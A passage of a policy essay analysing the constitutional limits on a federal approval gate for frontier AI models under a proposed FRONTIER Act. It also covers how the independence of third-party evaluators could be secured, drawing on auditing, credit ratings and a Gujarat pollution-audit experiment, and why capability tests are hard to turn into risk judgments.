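The best support for this argument comes from disputes over encryption software. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required a government license to export encryption code, including by posting it online. A Ninth Circuit panel ruled for him in 1999, but the court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case and never issued another. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

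Model weights are harder to classify as speech than source code, which people write and read. Training produces weights automatically, and a person can learn almost nothing from reading billions of numbers. But developers make expressive choices when they decide how a model should answer, and a court might protect those choices even if it did not treat the weights as speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. Higher courts have not settled the question.

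The government would reply that it was regulating what the model does. The Second Circuit accepted a similar argument in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a case about a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs. The court agreed that the code was speech but upheld a ban on posting it because the ban targeted the program's ability to unlock the discs. By the same reasoning, requiring approval for a model that can break into computer networks is more like requiring approval for an aircraft than for a newspaper.

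This reply works better for dangers where the act is easy to separate from the words, such as an AI agent breaking into a network. Heron's main danger is that it might explain how to make a pathogen, so the evaluator would be objecting to the content of its answers. A court would probably be more skeptical of a law that let the evaluator block a release on that basis, but could still uphold it. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court closely scrutinized a ban on training and advising terrorist groups because the ban covered speech, but upheld it on national-security grounds.

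How the developer releases the model might also matter. Posting Heron's weights for anyone to download looks more like publication than running Heron as a paid service does. That would be an awkward result, because downloadable weights are the form of release the government can't reverse.

### The safeguards in *Freedman v. Maryland*

If a court did treat a release gate as censorship, the approval process would have to meet the strict conditions the Supreme Court set in Freedman v. Maryland (1965). Ronald Freedman had shown a film in Baltimore without first submitting it to Maryland's board of censors. The state admitted that the board would have approved the film, but the Court overturned his conviction because the state's process gave exhibitors too little protection against a wrongful or slow refusal.

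Under *Freedman*, the censor must either approve the film or go to court within a brief, fixed period, and must prove there that the film is unprotected. Until the court rules, any restriction may only preserve the status quo, and only for a short time. The court must also decide promptly. A theater owner should not have to finance a long lawsuit to show a lawful film.

The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders don't follow this procedure. A provisional order could keep Heron offline for weeks with very little court review. After a final order, the developer would have to sue, and the judge could overturn the order only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. If *Freedman* applied, these provisions would be hard to defend as written.

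*Freedman* may not apply. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Court held that a city did not need the full *Freedman* safeguards for park permits, because officials were not judging what anyone planned to say. The *Thomas* rule might cover a test of whether Heron can take over a computer network, while *Freedman* might cover a test of what it says about viruses. Congress could reduce the uncertainty by requiring the government to go to court within a few days of any order. Anthropic's October draft comes closer to this than the House bill, because officials would have to persuade a court before blocking a model.

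Judges have sometimes stopped publication when the possible harm was extreme. In 1979 a federal judge barred *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere. An order against Heron would have the same practical problem if another model gave the same answers.

### Hearings and the burden of proof

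The Fifth Amendment's due process guarantee entitles a developer to notice and a fair chance to respond when the government takes away its liberty or property. The hearing normally comes before the government acts, but it can come afterward in an emergency. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let inspectors shut dangerous mines immediately, partly because mine operators could get a prompt response from officials.

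The FRONTIER Act would probably meet this standard. At a hearing on a provisional order, the developer could see the information behind the order and require the Secretary to show that "adequate evidence" supported it, though the bill doesn't define that phrase. The bill also lets the Secretary choose the hearing officer, so the developer would argue its case inside the department that issued the order. The mining law required officials to answer requests for temporary relief within five days, whereas the Secretary could take 30 days to hold a hearing and decide. That is a long time for an AI company, but probably not long enough to make the process unconstitutional.

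A release gate could put the burden of proof on the developer, as drug law does. Due process does not generally forbid this for product approval. It would raise a constitutional problem mainly if a court treated the release as speech, because *Freedman* puts the burden on the government.

Due process also requires a reasonably neutral judge. In *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927), the Supreme Court overturned a conviction by a mayor who earned extra money only when he found defendants guilty. An evaluator with a veto should therefore not earn more by failing Heron, or have an owner that sells a competing model. The Fifth Circuit rejected a similar challenge to the horse-racing authority because the law barred people with certain financial interests from its board and the challengers had not proved any self-dealing.

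The Supreme Court may soon limit federal agencies' power to impose fines without going to court. It heard arguments on the question in November 2026, in a case about temporary worker visas, and the justices seemed divided, according to *Supreme Court seems split over federal agencies' ability to fine* (Totenberg and Hopz, 2026). The case should matter little for the FRONTIER Act, because government lawyers would have to sue to collect its civil penalties.

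### Who must appoint the officials

The Constitution's Appointments Clause covers people who hold continuing federal offices and use significant government power. The president must nominate the most senior of these officers, and the Senate must approve them. Congress can let a department head appoint "inferior" officers, who work under a more senior official's supervision.

Private evaluators would probably fall outside the clause. In the racing case, the Fifth Circuit asked whether the government had created the Authority by special law, for public purposes, and kept permanent power to appoint most of its directors. It answered no to all three. An existing nonprofit or security company that applied for an IVO license would look at least as private.

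Some lawyers reject this test. Reason Foundation's friend-of-the-court brief, *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black*, argues that the Authority's members are federal officers because of the power they hold, even if the organization is nominally private. *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause* (Berry, 2026) made a similar argument in December. If the Supreme Court agreed, an evaluator with a binding veto might need a government appointment, which would defeat much of the purpose of using a private one. An evaluator that only gives advice would be less open to this challenge.

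The official who licenses the evaluators would clearly be a federal officer. The FRONTIER Act creates the position, Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, in a single line of its definitions and lets the Secretary fill it, although other under secretaries of commerce need Senate confirmation. The new under secretary would write the minimum requirements for safety frameworks and decide which IVOs get or lose licenses, so a company could reasonably question whether this is an inferior office.

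Two recent cases suggest that the answer depends on government supervision. In *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), the Supreme Court found a violation of the Appointments Clause because patent judges appointed by the Secretary of Commerce could make final decisions that no superior could review. In *Kennedy v. Braidwood* (2025), it upheld the appointment of a panel that decides which preventive care insurers must cover, because the health secretary could dismiss the members and block their recommendations.

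The bill wouldn't protect the AI under secretary from dismissal, which reduces the legal doubt about the office. But it doesn't expressly let the Secretary reverse the under secretary's licensing decisions. Congress could easily remove most of the remaining doubt by adding that power or requiring Senate confirmation for the under secretary. Otherwise, an IVO that lost its license could challenge the whole office. The emergency orders are less open to challenge because the Senate-confirmed Secretary makes the final decision and need only consult the under secretary.

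### What states could still do

Congress can override state laws on AI safety, and section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would override many of them, including laws on disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside auditing and incident reporting. The section specifically includes any state requirement that a developer obtain approval before releasing a model. Under the bill, California could not require such approval to address catastrophic risks, even though the bill would not create a federal approval requirement.

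States could still enforce general laws that don't target AI developers, protect minors, regulate how businesses use AI, and set conditions for their own purchases. California could therefore require a favorable evaluation before its agencies buy Heron. The bill blocks "new substantive obligations," so a state might argue that it doesn't reach existing laws. But the sponsors' summary lists existing laws as targets, which weakens that argument.

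Until Congress acts, states can regulate, but opponents may argue that their laws burden interstate commerce. President Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, partly on this ground. The order can't invalidate a law by itself, and the leading recent precedent favors the states. In *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court allowed California to ban pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, although most of the affected farms were outside California.

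A California law that applied equally to every frontier model offered in the state would have a decent chance of being upheld under *Ross*, but a law that banned a Texas company from releasing Heron to customers in Texas would have a much smaller chance. Downloadable weights fall between these cases because a developer can't easily publish them everywhere except California. A court would have to decide whether that burden was clearly excessive compared with the safety benefit, and *Ross* gives little guidance on how to compare them.

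The federal rule on private delegation does not bind state legislatures, but some state constitutions limit such delegation themselves. In 1997 the Texas Supreme Court struck down a law that let a foundation of cotton growers charge other growers for pest control. A state considering a private veto over releases would need to check its courts' decisions first.

### Three designs compared

Congress could let a private evaluator block Heron's release, let an agency block it after receiving the evaluator's recommendation, or leave the decision to the developer but require it to publish the evaluation.

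| Legal test | Binding private veto | Recommendation to an agency | Duty to publish an evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private delegation | Probably invalid unless an agency can step in first | Valid if the agency has the final say | Little risk |
| Free speech | Unsettled, and hard to fit with *Freedman* | Unsettled; prompt court review would help | Safer for facts than for opinions |
| Due process | Needs a neutral evaluator and a fast appeal | Needs a fair hearing, before or soon after the decision | Few problems |
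| Appointments | Risky if the Supreme Court looks at power instead of legal form | Needs a properly appointed official | Little risk for evaluators |
| State version if the FRONTIER Act passes | Overridden | Overridden | Overridden |

Under settled law, a private body may advise an agency that has the final say, and Congress may override state law. Courts have also settled what *Freedman* requires when it applies. They have not settled whether it applies to AI models or whether a private veto would be lawful, though the veto would probably fail. The Supreme Court could change that last prediction if it takes the horse-racing dispute.

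Even the duty to publish has legal limits. The Supreme Court has generally let governments require businesses to disclose uncontroversial facts about what they sell. But in 2024 the Ninth Circuit found that California had probably gone too far by making social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. A requirement to publish how often Heron's filters failed should be fairly easy to defend in court. Forcing the developer to state that Heron's risks outweigh its benefits would be harder to defend, so the law should let the evaluator state that conclusion under its own name.

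A publication duty can also become an unintended veto. If the law barred release until the evaluator had finished its report, a slow evaluator could hold up Heron indefinitely without finding anything wrong. The law could prevent this by setting a deadline, after which the developer could release the model and disclose that the evaluation was incomplete.

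## Who chooses and pays the evaluator

A deadline would stop a slow evaluator from holding up Heron, but it wouldn't make a lenient evaluator stricter. Under the FRONTIER Act, each of the largest developers would choose and hire its own IVO. Companies have hired their own auditors for decades, and borrowers their own rating agencies, so there is plenty of evidence about how this affects judgments, much of it discouraging. But an experiment in India found that changing how auditors are chosen, paid and checked can prevent most false reports.

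### Enron and Arthur Andersen

In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $52 million, of which $25 million was for the audit and $27 million was for consulting and other work. Andersen had given Enron clean opinions for years while the company hid debts and losses in partnerships that its finance chief helped run. In November 2001 Enron admitted that it had overstated its profits by almost $600 million since 1997, and it went bankrupt the next month.

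In February 2001, a group of Andersen partners met to discuss whether to keep Enron as a client. They worried about its accounting, but according to a record of the meeting, fees could reach $100 million a year, and they kept the client. A few weeks later, Andersen took Carl Bass, one of its in-house accounting experts, off Enron matters after Enron complained about his objections.

In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) blame the consulting fees and conclude that Andersen looked the other way to avoid upsetting a valuable client. That is probably right, but consulting was only about half of what Enron paid. Without it, Andersen would still have had $25 million a year to lose. Even the full $52 million was less than 1 percent of the firm's worldwide revenue, so Andersen could easily have survived without Enron. The partners who ran the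 account in Houston had much more at stake.

### What Congress changed in 2002

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 limited what else an auditor can sell to a public company it audits. The auditor may not keep the company's books, design its financial computer systems, value its assets or run its internal audit, among other services. It may still give tax advice if the board's audit committee approves in advance. The partner who leads the audit and the partner who reviews it must step aside after five years. A firm may not audit a company if one of the company's top executives worked on the company's audit at that firm during the previous year.

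The act also took the hiring decision away from managers. The audit committee now appoints, pays and oversees the auditor, and its members can't accept other fees from the company. This makes sense for accounts because managers prepare them and may have something to hide, while the committee represents shareholders, who lose money if the accounts are false.

An audit committee would help less with AI releases than it does with financial audits. Heron's developer could ask independent directors to hire the evaluator, but those directors would still represent shareholders, who profit from the release, rather than the people a pathogen might harm.

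Underwriters Laboratories tests electrical goods and charges the manufacturers. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) thinks this works because the people who buy a product are usually the ones it could injure, so they want rigorous testing. Buyers of a frontier model have less reason to insist on rigorous testing.

### What happened when borrowers began to pay

Rating agencies originally charged investors. That became harder as photocopying got cheaper, because subscribers could share the ratings they had bought. Moody's began charging borrowers in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in July 1974. In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011) used this gap to study the effect of the change, comparing the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978.

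While only Moody's charged borrowers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P also began charging borrowers, its ratings rose to match Moody's. The average increase was about a fifth of a rating category, and it lowered the borrower's interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points. Ratings rose only for bonds that probably brought in higher fees, or whose borrowers had more to gain from a better rating. A general change in S&P's methods seems unlikely to explain this pattern.

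A higher rating isn't always a less accurate one, though. *The Impact of Issuer-Pay on Corporate Bond Rating Properties*, a 2014 paper on the same switches, found that agencies became relatively better at predicting defaults after they started charging borrowers. This may be because borrowers share more information with an agency they pay. Becker and Milbourn (2011) write in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* that agencies use a company's private information only if the company pays them. S&P may therefore have raised some ratings because it had learned favorable information about the borrowers.

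AI developers could make a similar case for hiring their own evaluators, since a company will probably be more open with a firm it trusts. But a law can require access, as the FRONTIER Act does, without letting the developer choose who gets it.

Making someone else pay can also create a new conflict of interest. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes preliminary evidence that agencies paid by investors lean toward ratings that suit their clients' positions. The bias was smaller when the rated company had more sophisticated investors. If a competitor of Heron's developer paid for the evaluation, the evaluator might be too harsh.

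### Whether reputation and competition are enough

Daniel King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, expects competition to keep IVOs honest. Each would build a track record, developers would avoid those known for slow or incompetent work, and the Commerce Department could revoke the license of a careless one. Rating agencies used to say much the same about themselves. A former Moody's executive said in 1995 that preserving the agency's track record was "our bread and butter."

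A gap in the argument is that a developer in a hurry wants a quick, competent and reasonably priced IVO but has no particular reason to want a strict one.

Becker and Milbourn tested the effect of competition by studying the growth of Fitch, the third large rating agency. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Its growth varied by industry. Between the late 1990s and the early 2000s, its average share rose from 17 to 42 percent in real estate, but only from 12 to 15 percent in most kinds of transport. If competition improved ratings, the ratings from S&P and Moody's should have improved most in the industries where Fitch grew most.

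S&P and Moody's seem to have done worse as Fitch's market share grew. Their ratings went up and became less closely related to the interest rates investors demanded. S&P's ratings also became poorer predictors of default. In one version of the analysis, companies with speculative ratings were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies with investment-grade ratings when Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was high. Becker and Milbourn think an agency protects its reputation for the sake of future profits, and that competition left S&P and Moody's with less profit to protect.

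Bae, Kang and Wang dispute this in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015). They found no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings after accounting for unobserved differences between industries. Becker and Milbourn had also tried to rule out such differences, so the dispute is largely about statistical method. Even if ratings did not rise, that wouldn't by itself explain why they became worse at predicting default.

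The evidence on government bonds is mixed too. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* found that S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ones after Dominion, a smaller agency that the SEC recognized in 2003, gained share. It also found that regulatory pressure made agencies less inclined to inflate ratings.

Competition has a better record among stock analysts than among credit rating agencies. Becker and Milbourn point out that investors pay indirectly for the analysts' advice they use, and that many of the predictions are short-term, so investors soon find out who was right. A bond, by contrast, may take 10 or 20 years to mature.

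AI evaluators would get even less feedback about catastrophic risk. Suppose a careless IVO has approved 20 models, each with a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster. The chance that none of them will is 82 percent, and in that case the IVO will have the same clean record as a careful competitor. Reputation could work better for common failures, such as filters that users get around within a week of release. For rare disasters, King's argument depends mostly on the threat to an IVO's license, and Weil doubts that the government would have enough expertise to know when to revoke one.

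### Shopping among honest evaluators

A developer can get a misleading sign-off even if every evaluator is honest. The economists Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp showed how this can happen with credit ratings in a 2009 model. Each agency makes an unbiased but imperfect estimate, and the seller sees several ratings before choosing which to publish. The agencies nearly agree about a simple bond, so the seller gains little by choosing, but they disagree enough about a complex security to make choosing the best rating worthwhile.

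Suppose two agencies are each equally likely to rate a security one notch too high or one notch too low. At least one rating will be too high three times out of four, so the higher rating will be half a notch too high on average. If the security is so complex that each agency misses by three notches, that average rises to one and a half notches. Neither agency has done anything wrong, but investors who see only the higher rating will pay too much.

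Becker and Milbourn doubt that ratings shopping matters much for ordinary corporate bonds, because Moody's and S&P rate nearly all of them whether or not the borrower pays. Issuers of mortgage securities, however, could prevent an unwanted rating by withholding the data. Frontier models resemble mortgage securities because they are complex and evaluators can't examine them thoroughly without the developer's help.

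Suppose Heron is unsafe and each evaluator has a 10 percent chance of wrongly passing it. If the developer privately tries five evaluators and their errors are independent, the chance that all five catch the problem is 0.9⁵, or 59 percent. The developer therefore has a 41 percent chance of getting at least one pass, which it can publish without disclosing the failures.

Evaluators probably don't make independent errors, because many of them use similar tests and hire people with similar training. The last column of the table assumes a 5 percent chance that all five evaluators share a blind spot and pass Heron. Otherwise they make independent errors, at a rate that keeps each evaluator's overall chance of a wrong pass at 10 percent.

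| What the law requires | Chance that unsafe Heron qualifies, independent errors | Chance with a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| At least one pass out of five | 41% | 27.5% |
| A majority of passes | 0.9% | 5.1% |
| Five passes | 0.001% | 5.0% |

The shared blind spot makes shopping for an evaluator less rewarding, but it also makes agreement among evaluators much less reassuring. All five will wrongly pass Heron only once in 100,000 times if their errors are independent, but about once in 20 with the blind spot. Requiring all five to pass a model would also block many safe ones. If each evaluator independently fails a safe model 10 percent of the time, the rule will block 41 percent of safe models.

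Requiring developers to disclose every engagement would change how much evidence a pass provides that a model is safe, though not the developer's chance of getting one. Suppose evaluators are right 90 percent of the time about both safe and unsafe models, and their errors are independent. A result of one pass and four failures is then 729 times as likely for an unsafe model as for a safe one. A customer who saw only the pass, and assumed that the developer had asked just one evaluator, would think it nine times as likely for a safe model as for an unsafe one. A customer who knew that the developer might have privately tried five evaluators would put that ratio at only about 2.4.

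Disclosure would have to cover evaluations that ended early, or a developer could dismiss an evaluator just before it wrote an unfavorable report. Under US securities rules, a public company that changes auditors must announce the change within four business days and describe any recent disagreements with the departing auditor over its accounts. The auditor must then state whether it agrees with the company's description.

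The FRONTIER Act is less specific. For each new model, the developer must publish information on "the extent to which a third party was utilized" in assessing it. This requirement might not cover an evaluator the developer had dismissed.

### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on changing these incentives comes from a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the state's pollution regulator and reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Since 1996, highly polluting factories had needed a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hired an auditor, who visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and sent the results to the regulator.

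The old system had fairly strict rules. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years and could lose it for filing false reports. No firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. But factories typically paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant would have cost around 40,000, so some auditors were probably skipping measurements.

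The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to a new system. Each of these factories had to use an auditor the researchers picked at random. The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund, whatever it reported. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a fifth of the readings. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy, so that the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

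Late in the second year, the engineers also took readings at factories under the old system. Auditors there had reported that 93 percent of plants met the limit for particles in smoke, with most of the readings just below it. The engineers found that 59 percent were over the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported compliance in about 29 percent of readings. The new system cut that to roughly 5 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more violations at factories under the new one, so the improvement did not come just from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

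About six months after the last audits, pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower on average at factories in the new system than at those in the old one. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The size of the effect is uncertain because a few very dirty factories under the old system strongly influenced it. Capping the most extreme 1 percent of readings shrank the reduction to 0.11 standard deviations.

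Only the worst polluters cleaned up, probably because of how the regulator punished violations. It rarely imposed its harshest penalties on factories slightly over the limit, but it threatened to close or cut off power to most of those at more than ten times the limit. Honest audits changed factories' behavior when they expected a serious penalty. An honest report on Heron might likewise have little effect if the developer could ignore it.

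The experiment can't show which of the changes mattered most, because every factory in the new system got the whole package. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had some effect of its own, but the researchers did not randomize it separately. They argue that the parts depend on one another. A factory could still bribe a randomly assigned auditor if nobody repeated the readings, and auditors would still gain business by being lenient if factories could choose them. This is plausible. Either way, the experiment does not prove that a law adopting only central payment would work.

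### Remedies for AI

The FRONTIER Act already contains some of the simpler safeguards. For the annual audit, it bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and it bars the developer from making payment depend on the result. For IVOs, the House bill leaves most of the conflict-of-interest rules to the Commerce Department. An applicant must show its independence "from the artificial intelligence industry." It isn't clear how an organization could do that if most of its income came from a few AI companies.

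An evaluator's staff can have conflicts of interest too. Koivula and Tlaie point out that evaluators often recruit from AI companies, and these recruits may own shares they can't yet sell. Others may hope to work for a company they are evaluating. A waiting period like the one in Sarbanes-Oxley would help, though it might discourage some of the few people who can do the work.

None of these rules deals with repeat business. Suppose Heron's developer is one of four clients that each pay an IVO $10 million a year. The law can forbid the developer to pay less after a bad report, but the developer can still hire another IVO the next year, and the first would lose a quarter of its income. A fixed term of several years, with early dismissal only if the government agreed, would weaken that threat.

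Compulsory rotation would limit how long an evaluator could work for one developer, but the developer could still replace one lenient evaluator with another. Gujarat's three-year limit had not prevented false reports. Three former SEC chairmen recommended mandatory rotation of audit firms when Congress was considering Sarbanes-Oxley, but Congress required only partners to rotate. Koivula and Tlaie want AI evaluators to rotate, as auditors of listed companies in the United Kingdom must. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business. That seems a good reason not to make AI evaluators rotate every year.

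The most direct way to prevent shopping is to have a regulator assign the evaluator. In 2010 the US Senate voted to create a board that would assign rating agencies to complex securities. The final Dodd-Frank Act required a study first, and the SEC never set up the system. An AI version would be harder to run than Gujarat's because there are only a few large developers and not many qualified evaluators. Officials might also use assignments to favor or punish a company. Drawing evaluators at random from a list of specialists in each field could reduce that risk. A biology team would test Heron's filters, for example, and a cybersecurity team would test its hacking ability.

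Someone must still pay the assigned evaluator. Koivula and Tlaie propose a common fund to which each leading AI company would give 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which they estimate at about $10 million to $50 million per company. The fund, run by an independent nonprofit, would select and pay the evaluators. This would stop a developer from rewarding a particular evaluator, but if contributions were voluntary, the companies could still threaten to stop paying when evaluators became too strict.

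A compulsory levy would be safer. Public companies already pay one to support the PCAOB. Drug companies pay the FDA more than $4 million for a typical application with clinical data, but they can't take the application to a more lenient agency. Critics worry that these fees make the FDA too eager to please the industry as a whole, and an AI levy could have the same effect.

Funding evaluations from taxes would avoid that problem but leave evaluators dependent on Congress. CAISI's funding of roughly $11 million a year is close to what Koivula and Tlaie would collect from the smallest contributor to their fund. Weil would instead require developers to carry liability insurance, so the insurers who judged the risk would also pay if they were wrong.

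Given the evidence from Gujarat, the best arrangement is probably a compulsory levy, assigned evaluators, and a second team that repeats some of the tests without warning. The second team could recheck Heron's filters if it had the same version of the model, but it could not check a judgment about acceptable risk by repeating tests.

An accuracy bonus would therefore have to be limited to repeatable results. Paying evaluators for each flaw they found would be simpler but would reward exaggeration.

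## What an evaluator can measure, and against what standard

The engineers in Gujarat could go back to a factory, repeat a reading and compare it with a legal limit. An evaluator can repeat some tests of Heron too, but nobody has set a limit that the results must meet. Auditors check accounts against detailed rules, and rating agencies can compare their grades with decades of defaults. AI evaluators don't yet have an equivalent of either, so they struggle to know what they can honestly sign.

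### Accounting rules and default records

Suppose Larch, the scooter maker, rents a factory for five years and pays $100,000 at the end of each year. US accounting rules require it to record the lease as a debt, equal to what those payments are worth today. If Larch would pay 6 percent interest on a similar loan, the debt is about $421,000. An auditor who thinks the rate should be 8 percent will get about $399,000. Both use the same calculation, and their figures differ by only about 5 percent.

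Rating agencies design their own methods, so two of them can grade the same company differently, and neither can prove the other wrong until the company pays its debts or defaults. S&P Global Ratings' *Default, Transition, and Recovery* (2025) gives the average share of companies in each grade that defaulted within one, five and ten years, based on data from 1981 to 2024.

| Rating | Within 1 year | Within 5 years | Within 10 years |
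|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | 0.00% | 0.34% | 0.67% |
| AA | 0.02% | 0.28% | 0.65% |
| A | 0.05% | 0.39% | 1.03% |
| BBB | 0.14% | 1.36% | 2.86% |
| BB | 0.56% | 5.75% | 10.44% |
| B | 2.93% | 15.60% | 22.02% |
| CCC/C | 26.12% | 46.53% | 50.43% |

Credit ratings rank companies roughly in order of default risk. Over one year, 97 percent of defaults came from companies rated BB or lower, which held only 41 percent of the ratings. AAA companies defaulted slightly more often than AA companies over five years, but defaults in both grades are so rare that a few can change the order.

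The default rate for a given credit grade varies from year to year. Among B-rated companies, it was 0.25 percent in 2007 and 10.87 percent in 2009. S&P can also be badly wrong about a particular company. It rated Silicon Valley Bank BBB+ a year before the bank failed in March 2023. But investors can look up these errors and decide how much to trust the next rating.

AI evaluators have no comparable record of catastrophes to check their judgments against. Smaller incidents might provide some evidence. The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill, would require developers to report critical safety incidents, such as losing control of a model, within 72 hours. But the Commerce Department would anonymize and aggregate the incidents in its yearly report to Congress, so outsiders couldn't check which evaluators had given those developers favorable reports. The department could check this itself, and the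 bill would be better if it required that.

### Mortgage securities before 2008

The closest parallel in finance is the rating of mortgage-backed securities before the 2008 crisis. To create these securities, banks pooled thousands of home loans and sold investors claims on the payments, divided into layers. The bottom layer took the first losses, and the top layer lost money only after every layer below it was wiped out. Because of this protection, rating agencies gave triple-A ratings to 80 to 95 percent of a typical subprime deal, which pooled loans to borrowers with poor credit.

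The agencies had little data on how such loans performed when house prices stagnated or fell, but the record they had looked excellent. According to a 2011 Senate subcommittee report, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, S&P found that only 0.04 percent of the mortgage securities it had originally rated AAA had defaulted by mid-September 2007. By then, S&P and Moody's had already begun mass downgrades.

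Moody's eventually downgraded 83 percent of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006. Among subprime securities from 2006 and 2007, rating agencies cut more than 90 percent of the AAA ratings to junk. According to *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, S&P downgraded or issued warnings on more than 6,300 mortgage securities on one day in January 2008.

Downgraded securities don't always default, and many investors in the top layers eventually got most of their money back. But the same rating had clearly implied different default risks for structured securities and companies. S&P Global puts the long-run five-year default rate at 3.49 percent for AAA structured securities, which include mortgage deals, and 0.34 percent for AAA companies.

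One of the agencies' worst mistakes was to underestimate how many borrowers might default together. Suppose a pool contains 100 loans, each with a 5 percent chance of default, and the top layer loses money only if more than 20 default. If defaults are independent, the chance of that is about 1 in 50 million.

Now suppose there is a 10 percent chance that house prices fall across the country, and each loan then has a 30 percent chance of default. If prices don't fall, each loan has about a 2.2 percent chance of default, so the average is still 5 percent. The chance that the top layer loses money is now almost 10 percent. An analyst who looked only at the average default rate could not have told these two pools apart. The agencies' models allowed for some correlation, but far too little.

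Congress's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded that rating agencies and financial institutions had treated mathematical models as reliable predictors of risk and had too often used them in place of judgment. Being paid by issuers gave the agencies a reason not to examine the risks more closely, but even an independent agency would have had the same short history to work from.

AI evaluators have a similar problem with correlation. Every copy of Heron has the same weaknesses, so if one person finds a way around its filters and posts it online, thousands of others can use it the same day. Evaluators have even less history than the agencies did. The agencies' errors came to light fairly quickly because homeowners make monthly payments, and analysts could see them falling behind. An evaluator that underestimated a catastrophic risk might get no such warning.

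### From a test score to a judgment about risk

A capability test measures what a model can do under certain conditions. To get from that result to the risk of a disaster, an evaluator has to make several further estimates, and the test doesn't help with most of them.

Two biology studies show how large the first gap can be. On the *Virology Capabilities Test* (April 2025), a set of difficult questions about practical laboratory problems, OpenAI's o3 model answered 43.8 percent correctly, while expert virologists averaged 22.1 percent on questions chosen to match their specialties. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial from that summer that randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt laboratory work related to making a virus, with either AI models or only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2 percent completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6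 percent of the internet group.

The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks. So few people in either group finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit, and today's models are much more capable than those in the trial. Still, an evaluator who had seen only the written test would probably have been much more worried than one who had seen only the trial.

A good test concentrates on the steps that would stop an attacker who didn't have the model's help. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) calls this a bottleneck assessment. For biological weapons, experts identify the hardest steps in making one, and a reviewer checks whether the questions test those steps or just general microbiology. The same doubt applies to hacking tests, because a model that is good at security puzzles may not be able to break into a real company.

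Even with a good test, Heron's evaluator would have to estimate how many people might try to make a pathogen, how often they would get past the filters, how much the model's help would matter, and how likely they would be to succeed without getting caught. Multiplying these gives the expected number of successful attacks. If each of the four estimates is three times too low, the result is 81 times too low. The errors would usually partly cancel, but testing Heron more thoroughly would do little to improve the estimates about people.

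CDT calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to. An auditor of Larch's lease has a much easier job, because the rules specify which number to calculate.

### Why the same model gets different results

A model's score also depends on how the evaluator runs the test. In 2024 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 solved between 2.7 and 28.3 percent of the problems in one software test, depending on the tools and instructions it was given. An evaluator who used only the weakest setup would have greatly underestimated what the model could do.

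A model's test results also depend on how long the evaluator lets it work. In a 2026 study of simulated network attacks, the UK's AI Security Institute found that letting models use 100 million tokens, or pieces of text, instead of 10 million improved performance by up to 59 percent. It saw no sign that the gains were leveling off. A model that fails within an evaluator's token limit might succeed for a criminal group that lets it use more.

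Smaller choices can also change a result. The Frontier Model Forum notes that models can be surprisingly sensitive to slight changes in wording, and that scoring methods and the randomness setting matter too. Results also depend on whether the safeguards are on. The UK institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra with safeguards off, but a release decision may need results with them on and off.

A model's success on a test is therefore better evidence than its failure. If Heron breaks into a well-protected network, the evaluator knows it has that ability, but if it fails, the evaluator may just have used the wrong tools or stopped too soon. A sign-off relies mostly on failures like this.

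The Frontier Model Forum says the lack of technical standards makes evaluators' results hard to compare. The FRONTIER Act would only partly fix this. Each applicant for an IVO license would propose its own benchmarks and methods, and the Commerce Department would decide whether they were adequate. The department would also set minimum requirements for assessments, but the bill doesn't require a common set of tests. Two licensed IVOs could reach different conclusions about Heron because they measured different things.

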